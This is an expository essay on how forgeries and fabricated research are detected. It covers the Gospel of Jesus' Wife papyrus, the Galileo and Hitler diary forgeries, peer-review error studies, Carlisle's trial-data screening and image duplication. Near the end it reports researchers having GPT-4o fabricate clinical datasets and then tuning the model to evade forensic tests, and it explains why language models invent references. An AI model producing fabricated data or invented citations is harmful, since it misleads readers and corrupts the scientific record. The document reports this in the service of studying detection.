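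Borrowing alone does not prove forgery, since ancient writers also reused each other's words. Timo Paananen objected that, by Watson's reasoning, Papyrus Köln 255 would also be a forgery, though scholars accept it as a piece of an ancient gospel. The objection was good because it tested the method for false alarms. Bernhard (2012), in *How The Gospel of Jesus's Wife Might Have Been Forged*, answered that the Cologne papyrus reuses one continuous passage from the Gospel of John. The Jesus' Wife fragment instead combines snippets of at most four words from different places in *Thomas*, as someone who could barely write Coptic might do.

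Bernhard also proposed that the source was an interlinear edition, which prints an English equivalent under each Coptic word, posted by Michael Grondin, who runs a website about *Thomas*. When Grondin made a PDF of it in November 2002, he made a typing error that left out a one-letter prefix, *m-*, which marks the word for "life" as the object of its verb. The first line of the papyrus lacks the same prefix, but the ancient manuscript of *Thomas* and Grondin's other versions have it. Bernhard compares the result to writing "She played the dog for me" instead of "She played with the dog for me".

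Philologists have long used shared mistakes to work out which manuscript someone copied from which. Two scribes will often agree on a correct reading whatever they are copying from, but they seldom make the same slip independently. It does sometimes happen, and King found four similar omissions in personal letters from the fourth century. We would therefore expect the missing prefix if a forger used the PDF, while in an ancient text it would be unusual but possible.

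Bernhard bases his case on five oddities in a fragment with only seven lines of more than one word. The table is based on his account on the NT Blog and includes some of the defences other scholars offered.

| Line | Oddity | Explanation if ancient | Explanation if copied from Grondin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A word breaks across two lines exactly where it does in the *Thomas* manuscript | Coincidence, since the word is very common | The edition keeps the manuscript's line breaks |
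| 1 | The prefix before "life" is missing | A few ancient writers also left it out | The 2002 PDF lacks it because of a typing error |
| 4 | No word introduces Jesus' speech | Non-standard grammar that has some parallels | In the edition, that word stands on the next line |
| 6 | "Wicked" has a form that does not fit "man" | A rare and poorly understood usage | The form fitted a different noun in *Thomas* |
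| 6 | One verb has two conflicting prefixes | The verb is a different one, meaning "swell" | The English words under the Coptic make sense together |

The last oddity depends on how one reads a badly formed letter. King read the line as "Let wicked people swell up", but Bernhard's reading makes it nonsense in Coptic, roughly "Let no wicked man does bring". Bernhard also chose all five features after studying the fragment, and a determined critic can find oddities in many genuine texts.

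The owner's English translation was a better test. The owner had sent it to King with the photographs, and in 2012 *Smithsonian* quoted one line, "Jesus said this to them: My wife". Nothing on the papyrus corresponds to "this". Grondin prints "this" under the small Coptic word that normally introduces speech, and that word is missing from line 4. In April 2014, Bernhard and his colleague Mark Goodacre concluded from the single extra word that the owner's translation depended on Grondin's English. They could not check this against the rest of the translation because King had not yet published it.

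She released it on August 27, 2015, and two days later Bernhard (2015) showed in a blog post that all seven of the longer lines followed Grondin. The first line includes the word "for", which is in *Thomas* but not on the papyrus. In line 3 the translator used Grondin's unusual "abdicate" where the normal meaning is "deny". The translator also mixed up two Coptic letters. Bernhard and Goodacre had committed themselves before they saw the document, so nobody could say they had looked for resemblances afterwards.

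It is much more likely that the papyrus and the translation came from the same cutting and pasting than that an owner who knew no Coptic used Grondin's edition to decipher a genuine papyrus. That owner would have had to match line after line to its counterpart in *Thomas* by June 2011, more than a year before Watson did.

Bagnall later explained why he had been wrong. Modern Reformation's *Veritas*, a review of a book about the affair, quotes him as wondering how anyone could be "so sophisticated and so unsophisticated at the same time". The patchwork explains this, because the forger took good Coptic from *Thomas* and made mistakes when rearranging it.

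### What the laboratory tests could show

In April 2014, the *Harvard Theological Review* published King's article together with tests of the papyrus and ink. King wrote that the tests consistently gave positive evidence of antiquity. Harvard Magazine's *Papyrus and lampblack from the Gospel of Jesus's Wife appear ancient* (2014) reported the results and the response of the Egyptologist Leo Depuydt, who was certain that the text was modern. He pointed out that a forger could write on ancient papyrus with lampblack, the soot that ancient scribes used to make ink. King had noted in 2012 that dealers sell blank scraps of old papyrus.

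Radiocarbon dating measures when the papyrus plant died, so it cannot distinguish an old text from a new one written on old papyrus. A laboratory in Arizona got a date between 410 and 200 BCE, which is before Christianity, but doubted the result because it could not finish cleaning the tiny sample. A second test, by Harvard and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, gave 659 to 869 CE. If the second date is right, the papyrus is centuries too young for King's original fourth-century dating.

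The ink tests were weaker still. Chemists used Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance from how it scatters laser light, and found soot that resembled the soot in dated ancient inks. Rabin and Hahn (2020), in *Detection of Fakes*, reply that this method cannot date carbon ink. They also criticise the infrared test of the papyrus, which covered fourteen spots, each a tenth of a millimetre across. The test found uniform material, but ancient papyrus usually contains uneven deposits of salts and minerals, so this result did little to support authenticity. National Geographic reported a more relevant observation, that no ink had pooled in damaged parts of the papyrus. Pooled ink would have suggested recent writing, but a careful or lucky forger could have avoided it.

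Krutzsch and Rabin (2015), in *Material Criteria and their Clues for Dating*, confirmed that the papyrus was ancient but judged the tests to be of little or no value for dating the writing. A laboratory can refute a claim of age far more easily than it can confirm one. In 2001, Raman spectroscopy exposed the Vinland map, a supposedly fifteenth-century map of the coast of North America, by detecting a modern pigment in the ink. If a forger uses only materials that were available in the period, laboratory tests may have nothing to detect.

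The chemists also compared the fragment with a second papyrus from the same owner, a piece of the Gospel of John in Coptic, which they took to be genuine. Weeks after the results came out, the Coptic scholar Christian Askeland showed that this second papyrus was forged. It shared 17 line breaks with a 1924 printed edition of another manuscript because the forger had copied every second line, forgetting to skip a line only once, where two pages of the edition had to be turned. The dialect had also died out before the papyrus's radiocarbon date. Askeland then argued that the same hand had written the Jesus' Wife fragment, and other Coptic specialists agreed, so the resemblance that had seemed to support the fragment became evidence against it.

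### Tracing the owner

The owner, who had asked King not to name him, also gave her papers about the fragment's past. They included a November 1999 contract in which a Berliner named Hans-Ulrich Laukamp sold him six Coptic papyri, and a July 1982 letter to Laukamp about the John fragment, with the signature of the Egyptologist Peter Munro. An unsigned, undated note credited another Berlin professor, Gerhard Fecht, with spotting the reference to Jesus' wife. Laukamp, Munro and Fecht had all died by the time King received the papers. The 1982 date was also convenient, because Egypt claims all antiquities discovered after 1983.

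These papers could also be checked. Bernhard noticed that in the letter Fecht dates the John fragment as early as the second century, although an expert of his standing would have known that no Coptic survives from then. The owner also changed his account of the purchase, first telling King that he had bought the papyri in 1997 from a man who had obtained them in East Germany in the 1960s, and later that they had been in the man's family before the Second World War. The journalist Owen Jarus found the representative of Laukamp's estate, who said that Laukamp had been a toolmaker with no interest in antiquities.

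Jarus and several scholars came to suspect Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida who had been Laukamp's business partner. *More on the Gospel of Jesus' Wife and Walter Fritz* (2016), a post by Askeland on Evangelical Textual Criticism, describes how they found another doubtful papyrus on the website of Fritz and his wife's art business, and then a 1991 article by Fritz in an Egyptology journal. In June 2016, after a much longer investigation, the journalist Ariel Sabar reported in *The Atlantic* that Fritz had studied Egyptology at the Free University of Berlin, where Munro and Fecht had worked, and that someone had registered the web address gospelofjesuswife.com in his name weeks before King's announcement. Barford (2016) notes that Sabar also established that the letterhead on the letter Munro supposedly wrote in 1982 was not in use before 1990.

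Fritz at first denied that he owned the papyrus or had studied Egyptology at the Free University. He then admitted in writing that he owned it, but he has denied forging it, and Sabar did not prove who forged it. King responded within a day that the new evidence tipped the balance towards forgery. According to Christian Today's *'Gospel of Jesus' wife' was probably forged, academic who discovered it concedes*, she said that all the material Fritz had given her about the papyrus's history appeared to be fabricated.

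Most specialists had already made up their minds from the text, but years of linguistic argument did not persuade King. The ownership history did, perhaps because a defender can explain each grammatical oddity as one more exception, while a letterhead from the wrong decade is hard to explain away. A forger of provenance also has to invent facts about real people, offices and dates, and there may be records elsewhere to check them against. Kruger's *The Likely Forger Behind the Gospel of Jesus' Wife* quotes the scholar Christopher Jones, who thought provenance was perhaps the hardest thing of all to forge. King could have started checking it in 2010, before any argument about grammar.

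### Comparing the object with its relatives

Copies of a printed edition come from the same type, so a bibliographer can check a doubtful copy against the others. Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius*, the 1610 report of his first observations with a telescope, came out in about 550 copies with etchings of the moon. In 2005 a New York dealer acquired a copy that had watercolours instead. The art historian Horst Bredekamp attributed the watercolours to Galileo, and a team of specialists studied the book and took it for a set of printer's proofs. They published two volumes about it in 2011.

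Nick Wilding, a historian at Georgia State University, had agreed to review the volumes. He noticed that a library stamp on the title page, supposedly that of Galileo's patron Federico Cesi, did not match the stamp in books Cesi had owned. He began to compare other details and wrote to members of the team with his doubts. Their further work uncovered more anomalies. One was on the title page, where the word *periodis* had become *pepiodis*, with a joined "pi" that appears in no other copy. By 2012, the evidence showed that someone had printed the book from photopolymer plates. These modern plastic plates are made from a photographic image and press into the paper much as metal type does. Marino Massimo De Caro, an Italian book dealer who had sold the copy, later told a journalist that he had forged it.

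The team did have the paper and ink scientifically tested, and it had two undisputed copies for comparison. Rabin and Hahn (Hahn had co-edited one of the team's volumes) write that the scholars missed or ignored several peculiarities that the tests revealed, seemingly because they were so taken with the idea of having found Galileo's own drawings. The tests were meant to add to the study of a book presumed to be genuine. The theory that the book was a set of proofs probably made matters worse. Proofs often differ from the finished edition, so the theory gave the team a ready explanation for unusual features. It could not explain the stamp, which was Wilding's first clue.

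Comparison also fails when the samples assumed to be genuine are forged. In April 1983, the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had some sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries, which its reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought from the forger Konrad Kujau. The magazine had sent sample pages to three handwriting examiners, who concluded that Hitler had written them. But the comparison samples they received included documents from Heidemann's own collection that Kujau had also forged, so the handwriting matched partly because Kujau had written both. The American manuscript dealer Kenneth Rendell, who compared a volume with genuine writing by Hitler, found that even common capital letters differed.

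Two weeks after *Stern*'s announcement, the West German Federal Archives declared the diaries forged. Laboratories had found a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers did not use until after the war. The archivists also found that Kujau had copied much of the text, including mistakes, from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. The copied mistakes are the same kind of evidence as the missing letter in Grondin's PDF.

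The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had at first vouched for the diaries, partly because there were so many of them. He could not see why a forger would write sixty volumes when six would have been enough. But Kujau was mostly copying, so extra volumes took little work, and *Stern* paid for each one. Bagnall made a similar mistake about the papyrus. Both men judged what a forger would bother to do, or be able to do, by the forgers they could imagine.

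### How often the critics are wrong

Nobody knows the error rate of these methods, because nobody can count the forgeries that still pass as genuine. If scholars have exposed 100 forged documents in an archive, they have caught 91% of the forgeries if it contains 110 and 10% if it contains 1,000. The published record of exposures would be the same in both cases.

That record also overrepresents certain kinds of forgery. The Donation, the papyrus and the Hitler diaries all contained sensational claims that gave someone a reason to object. Valla, for example, wrote while secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in a territorial dispute with the pope. Forgeries of leases or ordinary private letters attract no such opponents, and historians may still be citing many of them. As the historian Anthony Grafton has argued, forgers have also learned from the critics who exposed their predecessors,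 so success against old forgeries may not carry over to new ones.

Experts also seldom judge a suspect text without knowing its message. Everyone who judged the Jesus' Wife fragment knew what it said about Jesus, and Brown (2017), in *Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, observes that opinion divided partly along religious lines. Conservative and especially evangelical scholars were quick to call it a forgery, while more liberal ones tended to wait for laboratory results. The conservative scholars were right, but a critic who rejected every text with an unwelcome message would have been right about this one too. The fragment's exposure is therefore better evidence for Watson and Bernhard's method, which others could repeat, than for anyone's first impression.

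A black-box study like those for handwriting would help, but it would need genuine fragments that the participants had never seen, mixed with good new forgeries. Unpublished fragments are scarce, specialists in a language such as Coptic are few, and the forgeries could end up in circulation afterwards. Researchers can more easily test statistical analysis of style, because they have plenty of texts by known authors, but the method is poorly suited to forgeries assembled from genuine phrases.

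False alarms are hard to count for a different reason. If scholars reject a genuine text, people stop studying it and may not keep it. Later evidence sometimes shows that a rejected text is genuine. The Grolier Codex, a Maya book, surfaced in Mexico in the 1960s. Several experts dismissed it as a fake, but Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History confirmed in 2018 that it was genuine.

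The Shapira strips may be another such case. In 1883, Moses Shapira, an antiquities dealer in Jerusalem, offered the British Museum some strips of dark leather with a version of Deuteronomy in ancient Hebrew letters. The text differed from the biblical book in many places, even in the Ten Commandments. Shapira said that Bedouin had found the strips in a cave east of the Dead Sea. After only a brief look, the French scholar Charles Clermont-Ganneau declared that a forger had cut the leather from the margin of a fairly recent synagogue scroll. He was not neutral, because he had already exposed as fake a collection of supposedly ancient pottery that Shapira had sold. Christian David Ginsburg, who studied the strips for the museum over several weeks, also concluded that they were forged, and Shapira killed himself the following year.

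One argument against Shapira's strips in 1883 was that leather was unlikely to survive so long in that region. The argument is weaker now, because in 1947 Bedouin found the first Dead Sea Scrolls, many of them leather, in caves on the other side of the Dead Sea. But these scrolls are about two thousand years old, and Shapira's strips would have to be several centuries older to be genuine.

In 2021, the biblical scholar Idan Dershowitz argued in *The Valediction of Moses* that the text was genuine and older than Deuteronomy. Part of his evidence was a draft transcription of the strips, found among Shapira's papers in Berlin, with question marks, corrections and misreadings. Dershowitz reasoned that Shapira would not have had to puzzle over a text he had composed. He also argued that the text lacks features that scholars now consider late additions to the biblical story, and that a forger in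 the 1870s could hardly have known which ones to leave out.

The transcription is good evidence that Shapira did not write the text, but whoever sold it to him could have deceived him. Ronald Hendel and Matthieu Richelle replied in *Biblical Archaeology Review* that the letters do not match genuine inscriptions of any one period, and the epigrapher Christopher Rollston also found the script wrong. Dershowitz considers the surviving nineteenth-century drawings too unreliable to support an argument about letter shapes. Most specialists who have responded still think the strips were forged. Their objections to the script seem stronger than a judgment about what a forger could have known, since Bagnall and Trevor-Roper both made judgments of that kind and were wrong. The strips disappeared after a bookseller bought them at auction in 1885, so nobody can date the leather or examine the ink.

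## What peer reviewers catch, and what access to the data adds

A peer reviewer usually works without the original evidence, much like a historian who has only a later copy of a charter. Before publishing a study, a journal sends the manuscript to a few researchers who know the field. They see the text, tables, figures and references, but seldom the measurements behind the tables. They judge whether the study, if it happened as described, supports its conclusions, and they mostly take it on trust that it did happen.

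In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* recommends asking whether the allocation was random, whether anyone could have predicted it, whether the groups were similar at the start, and whether the researchers followed enough of the patients. A reviewer answers these questions from the authors' description of the trial, so someone who invents a trial can supply the right answers.

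### Errors planted in manuscripts

In the 1990s, medical journals began to test their reviewers with manuscripts that contained known errors. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The editorial *Peer review* (Smith, 1997) reports that 221 people responded. The median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not change how many errors they found.

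In another 1998 study, William Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug and put ten major errors into it. About 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal assessed it. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. Two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The researchers scored reviewers on finding faults in the trial's design and reporting, not on suspecting that the trial was invented.

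Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger test at the *BMJ*. They took three published trials about ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers, who knew they were in a study, received the first paper, and those who kept responding received the other two over the following months. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Overall, reviewers reported about 30% of the major errors and, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, about one in five of the minor ones.

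Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. That makes sense, since courses on clinical trials teach students to check the randomisation, while judging the context takes knowledge that isn't in the manuscript.

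These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Reviewers' verdicts in the later trial also look better than their error counts. On the second paper, reviewers without training reported an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors, but 76% correctly recommended rejection. However, every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the result doesn't show how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound one.

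### Whether training helps

Schroter and colleagues had designed their trial to test training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another got a package to study at home, and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the controls. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the averages were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71. These differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and for multiple testing.

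The benefit of training clearly shrank, but it may not have vanished. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine major errors and untrained ones 2.7, with a confidence interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90. This estimate isn't independent support, because it comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers and its numbers match the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, apparently with the two training groups combined. The same data therefore suggest that trained reviewers may still have found about half an error more per paper, though they missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors.

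Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection. The trial included no sound papers, so nobody can tell whether training improved the reviewers' judgment or only made them more critical in general.

Longer experience is not a reliable substitute. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, so the evidence is mixed.

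Adding a specialist has worked better than training generalists. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined two trials in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. The final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations on a scale of how clearly a paper reported its research, but a paper can also report an invented trial clearly.

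### Contradictions in a published paper

Planted errors are artificial, so reviewers might do better with real ones. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested readers on a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 known discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The study reported that patients attended examinations after they had died or dropped out. In one group, oxygen uptake went from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres per minute, a change of −7, but the study reported a change of −29.3.

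The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. The participants found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. Most participants (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. Those who had published more papers or spent longer on the task did slightly better, but the median number found was zero even among participants who were not students.

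Many readers had not really done what the researchers asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both main tables. Others had looked at the results for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. They had read the paper as people normally do, to learn what happened to the patients, instead of doing the more tedious work of checking whether the numbers agreed with each other.

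The 95% figure is not a general miss rate, because it comes from a single paper that Cole and colleagues chose for its many faults. The case does show how many faults can remain in print. The paper had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had it statistically reviewed again and let it stand.

### Why invented data are harder to see

In all of these tests, an attentive reader could have found the faults in the manuscript. Researchers who make an honest mistake in their method usually describe what they did, so a reviewer can see the mistake. Someone who invents data can describe a faultless method that was never carried out. A fabricated trial may even look better than a real one, because it need not include the dropouts and medication errors that occur in real trials.

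Smith's editorial lists an inability to detect fraud among the known weaknesses of peer review, but the planted-error trials did not measure this. Editors have mostly learned of this weakness from bad experiences. *Science* published two celebrated papers on stem cells in 2004 and 2005 and retracted both in 2006 after investigators found that the researchers had fabricated results. *Reply to discussion of "Editorial—The peer-review system"* (2006) quotes the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, as saying that peer review cannot detect fraud "if it is artfully done".

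Unlike ordinary reviewers, people who look for fabrication largely ignore a paper's argument and ask whether real measurements could have produced its numbers and pictures.

### Testing the published numbers

The simplest such test is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a whole-number scale and that their mean answer was 3.47. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.47.

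When a paper reports means to two decimals, a sample of 20 people can produce only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so a randomly invented mean has an 80% chance of failing the test. With 60 people the chance falls to 40%, and with 100 or more it is zero. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people. Twenty people who each answer five questions produce 100 answers, so every two-decimal mean is possible.

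Brown and Heathers applied the test to 71 suitable psychology articles. About half contained at least one impossible mean, and more than a fifth contained several. They requested the data for 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error, but only two needed extensive corrections. A failed test is evidence of a mistake, and most mistakes are innocent. For example, someone may have skipped a question, so the mean comes from 19 answers.

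The same reasoning applies to percentages. The heart-failure paper that Cole and colleagues used reported a finding in 18.1% of 200 patients, but any percentage of 200 patients should be a multiple of 0.5%. They point out that missing data could explain a figure like this too.

A more serious limitation for detecting fraud is that GRIM only catches people who make up a mean. Someone who makes up 20 individual answers and lets software calculate the mean will pass every time.

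John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist in Devon and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, developed a test for randomised trials that can sometimes catch invented patients. If patients were assigned to groups at random, any differences between the groups in age, height or weight before treatment are due to chance. A statistical test of each difference yields a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large. Across many honest trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 if the groups differ too much and near 1 if the groups are too similar. Carlisle is therefore suspicious of groups that match too closely, which an ordinary reviewer would be glad to see.

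Carlisle used the method to screen 5,087 published trials, and more than 80 had extreme values, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. An extreme value does not prove deceit. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated PREDIMED, a large diet trial, because its value was below 10⁻²¹, and retracted the paper. But Carlisle (2020) wrote in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* that PREDIMED was the only one of his earlier detections in which the authors had not been deceitful.

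The test also misses most false data. Carlisle applied it to all 526 randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. Twenty-five had a combined p-value below 0.01, when chance alone would produce about five. By other means he found false data in 73 of the trials, and a journal that looked further only when the p-value was below 0.01 would have missed 61 of them (84%).

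### What the spreadsheets revealed

For 153 of the 526 trials, Carlisle also obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He found false data in 67 of them, or 44%. Among the 373 trials for which he had only the manuscript and other documents, he found false data in six, or 2%. He labelled a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have had to retract it. Of the trials with spreadsheets, 40 (26%) were zombies, compared with three (1%) of the rest.

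A spreadsheet gives a forger many more chances to slip up. A typical paper reported five baseline measurements, or about ten means with their standard deviations, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. People filling thousands of cells get tired and start to copy. Carlisle coloured the cells by value so that repeated blocks stood out, and sorted the rows in different ways to bring copied patients together. He counted how often each final digit occurred. He also looked at the decimals alone, since a forger may change 71.3 to 74.3 and leave the .3 untouched. To test whether a repeated sequence could be a coincidence, he had a computer reshuffle the values many times and counted how often similar repeats appeared.

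Without a spreadsheet, he relied on forgers being careless. He recognised three zombies from the manuscript. One reported 32 patient counts, all of them even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the results independent, the chance of that would be about one in four billion. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong. The third contained data and graphs from a previously published paper.

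The comparison between 44% and 2% is not fair, because Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to request data for. Until March 2019, he asked only when he was suspicious of something, such as a strange result or an author with a bad record. After that, the journal routinely asked for data from seven countries: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The table separates the two periods, using the figures in his text.

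| Period | Trials with patient data | False data found | Trials without patient data | False data found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2017 to March 2019 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 298 | 4 (1%) |
| March 2019 to March 2020 | 137 | 59 (43%) | 75 | 2 (3%) |
| Whole study | 153 | 67 (44%) | 373 | 6 (2%) |

Suspicion about individual papers cannot explain much of the 44%, since most of the spreadsheets came from the second period, when most requests were routine. The choice of countries could still explain part of it. Carlisle writes that these countries submitted the most manuscripts, but his figures show more trials from France, Germany and Australia than from Iran or Turkey.

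A better comparison uses every trial submitted in each period, whether or not the journal had its data. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the policy changed and in 61 of 212 (29%) afterwards. His choice of which trials' data to request can't explain this difference, because both figures include trials whose data he didn't request. If false data was about equally common in both periods, he had been finding roughly one in eight of the cases he would have found under the later policy. Part of the increase could still be because he had more practice, put in more effort or became suspicious more readily.

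Carlisle examined one trial first without the patient data and then with it. *Anaesthesia* provisionally accepted the paper in September 2018, and he edited it through five revisions without noticing anything wrong. The journal requested the spreadsheet in March 2019, the month it published the paper. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the patients by age, height and weight, he found copied segments in many places. The analysis took him more than 24 hours.

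### How far to trust the 44%

Nobody checked Carlisle's verdicts against a known truth, so his false-alarm rate is unknown. His category of false data includes impossible values and wrong calculations as well as copied rows, and some of these are honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after the authors had corrected what the editors took to be minor, unintentional errors. The 26% of trials he called zombies is therefore closer to a rate of serious fabrication, though he used that label for incompetence as well as lying.

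Carlisle says that the main problem with his paper is that it records his opinion. He judged a trial more severely if its authors had submitted a zombie before, which is sensible for an editor who must decide what to publish but makes the resulting percentages harder to interpret. He also asks whether he found more false data in Chinese and Egyptian trials because he expected to. His country table suggests that the question is a fair one. Among the 137 spreadsheets he received after March 2019, false data turned up in 48 of the 108 from the seven listed countries and in 12 of the 29 from elsewhere, which are similar rates. But he called 34 of the 108 trials zombies and only one of the 29. Either the problems in the first group really were worse, or he was readier to condemn them. (Over the whole study, the table adds up to 75 trials with false data and the text says 73, the sort of discrepancy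 that most of the readers recruited by Cole and colleagues missed.)

He also missed cases, sometimes finding false data only on a second or third look. In one zombie he overlooked repeated sequences until the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data for them. Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with altered ages, heights or weights. He noticed this only when he opened the three spreadsheets together while writing his paper.

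Data from every trial would remove the problem of selection by country. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that between June 2023 and February 2024, the editors of *Anaesthesia* requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial they sent out for review. This excluded the manuscripts they had rejected at once.

### Duplicated and generated images

In laboratory biology, the evidence is often an image, and reviewers see the image itself instead of a summary, but they still miss many problems. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked 20,621 peer-reviewed papers from 40 journals by eye, looking for images that had been reused to show supposedly different experiments. She and two colleagues reported in 2016 that 3.8% of the papers contained at least one inappropriate duplication. In at least half of these, the images had features that suggested deliberate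 manipulation, such as rotation or retouching.

Some duplications happen because a researcher picks the wrong picture from a folder. A rotated copy with an altered background is harder to explain as a mistake. Like the exposures of forged manuscripts, the survey doesn't show what share of fabrications are caught. It could also detect only fabrication that reused an existing picture.

An image generator removes the need for reuse, since it can produce a new picture for each imaginary experiment. In 2024, Hartung and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to make images of stained tissue, and asked more than 800 participants to tell them from real ones. People with experience of tissue images did better than people without it, but still could not tell them apart reliably. The generator needed only a small number of real training images to produce convincing fakes.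 Experience with such images is a lower standard than years of work as a pathologist, so specialists might do better. But generators have improved since then, and a reviewer reading a paper for its argument has no particular reason to inspect each picture for signs of AI.

Editors can ask for the original microscope files, which are larger and contain technical details that a published figure lacks. Like asking for a spreadsheet, this helps because a forger has to invent more and make all of it consistent.

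### Datasets made by a language model

Requesting data is a weaker external check than visiting the hospital, because authors supply their own spreadsheets. It exposes forgers mainly because people are bad at inventing thousands of numbers. Carlisle's methods detect copying, favourite digits and other signs of human fatigue, which computer-generated data need not contain. A competent statistician could always have written a program to simulate a believable trial, and language models let people without that skill do the same.

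The first attempts to fabricate data with AI were poor. In 2023, Andrea Taloni and two other eye researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to invent data showing that one kind of corneal transplant worked better than another. The data it produced contradicted the evidence from real patients. *Nature*'s news team asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the file. They found that many patients' first names did not fit their recorded sex. Eye measurements before and after surgery were unrelated, though in real patients they would be correlated. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.

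Taloni and a larger group then tried to remove such signs, and published the results in 2025. They had GPT-4o make 12 datasets from simple requests and ran 304 forensic tests on them. Of these tests, 103 found signs of fabrication, including mismatched names, first visits that fell on weekends and wrongly calculated ages. The researchers then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these signs and made 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on the new datasets found anything, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

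The 14 flags in 304 test results are a rate of 4.6%. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine datasets, the usual tolerance in statistics, genuine files would have produced about 15 flags. The improved forgeries may therefore have been close to the point where stricter testing would mostly have added false alarms. The experiment favoured the forger in one way, because the same people wrote the instructions and chose the tests. An examiner with different tests might have caught the four forgeries that passed. But a real forger can also read the literature on detection, and the model in the experiment is now several generations old.

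As invented data become more convincing, detecting them will depend more on checks that don't rely on anything the authors send. A hospital can confirm whether it treated the patients, and an ethics committee can confirm whether it approved the trial. But Carlisle reports that universities and other employers were reluctant to investigate suspicious trials, and that the editors spent many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators abroad. When *Anaesthesia* rejected a zombie, its authors could submit it to another journal, and confidentiality kept the editors from warning anyone.

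Sometimes a public record is enough to show that a paper's data are wrong. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of Covid-19 drugs based on patient records that a company called Surgisphere said it had collected from hospitals around the world. Journalists at *The Guardian*, who had only the paper and a public count of deaths, noticed that the study counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by April 21, when the whole country had recorded only 67. All but one of the authors then admitted that they had no access to the data, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper within two weeks of publishing it.

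## How invented citations are found

*The Guardian* could check one number in the Surgisphere study because Australia publishes its Covid-19 deaths. A reference list has many more items to check. Nearly every entry names a work that should appear in a public catalogue, so a checker can look it up without the authors' help.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly adding a short piece of text that is likely to follow the text so far. Unless the system looks up a record and copies it, nothing ensures that the authors, title and year come from the same work. A famous paper appears in so many reference lists that the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure paper, the most likely names and title words may belong to several different works or to none.

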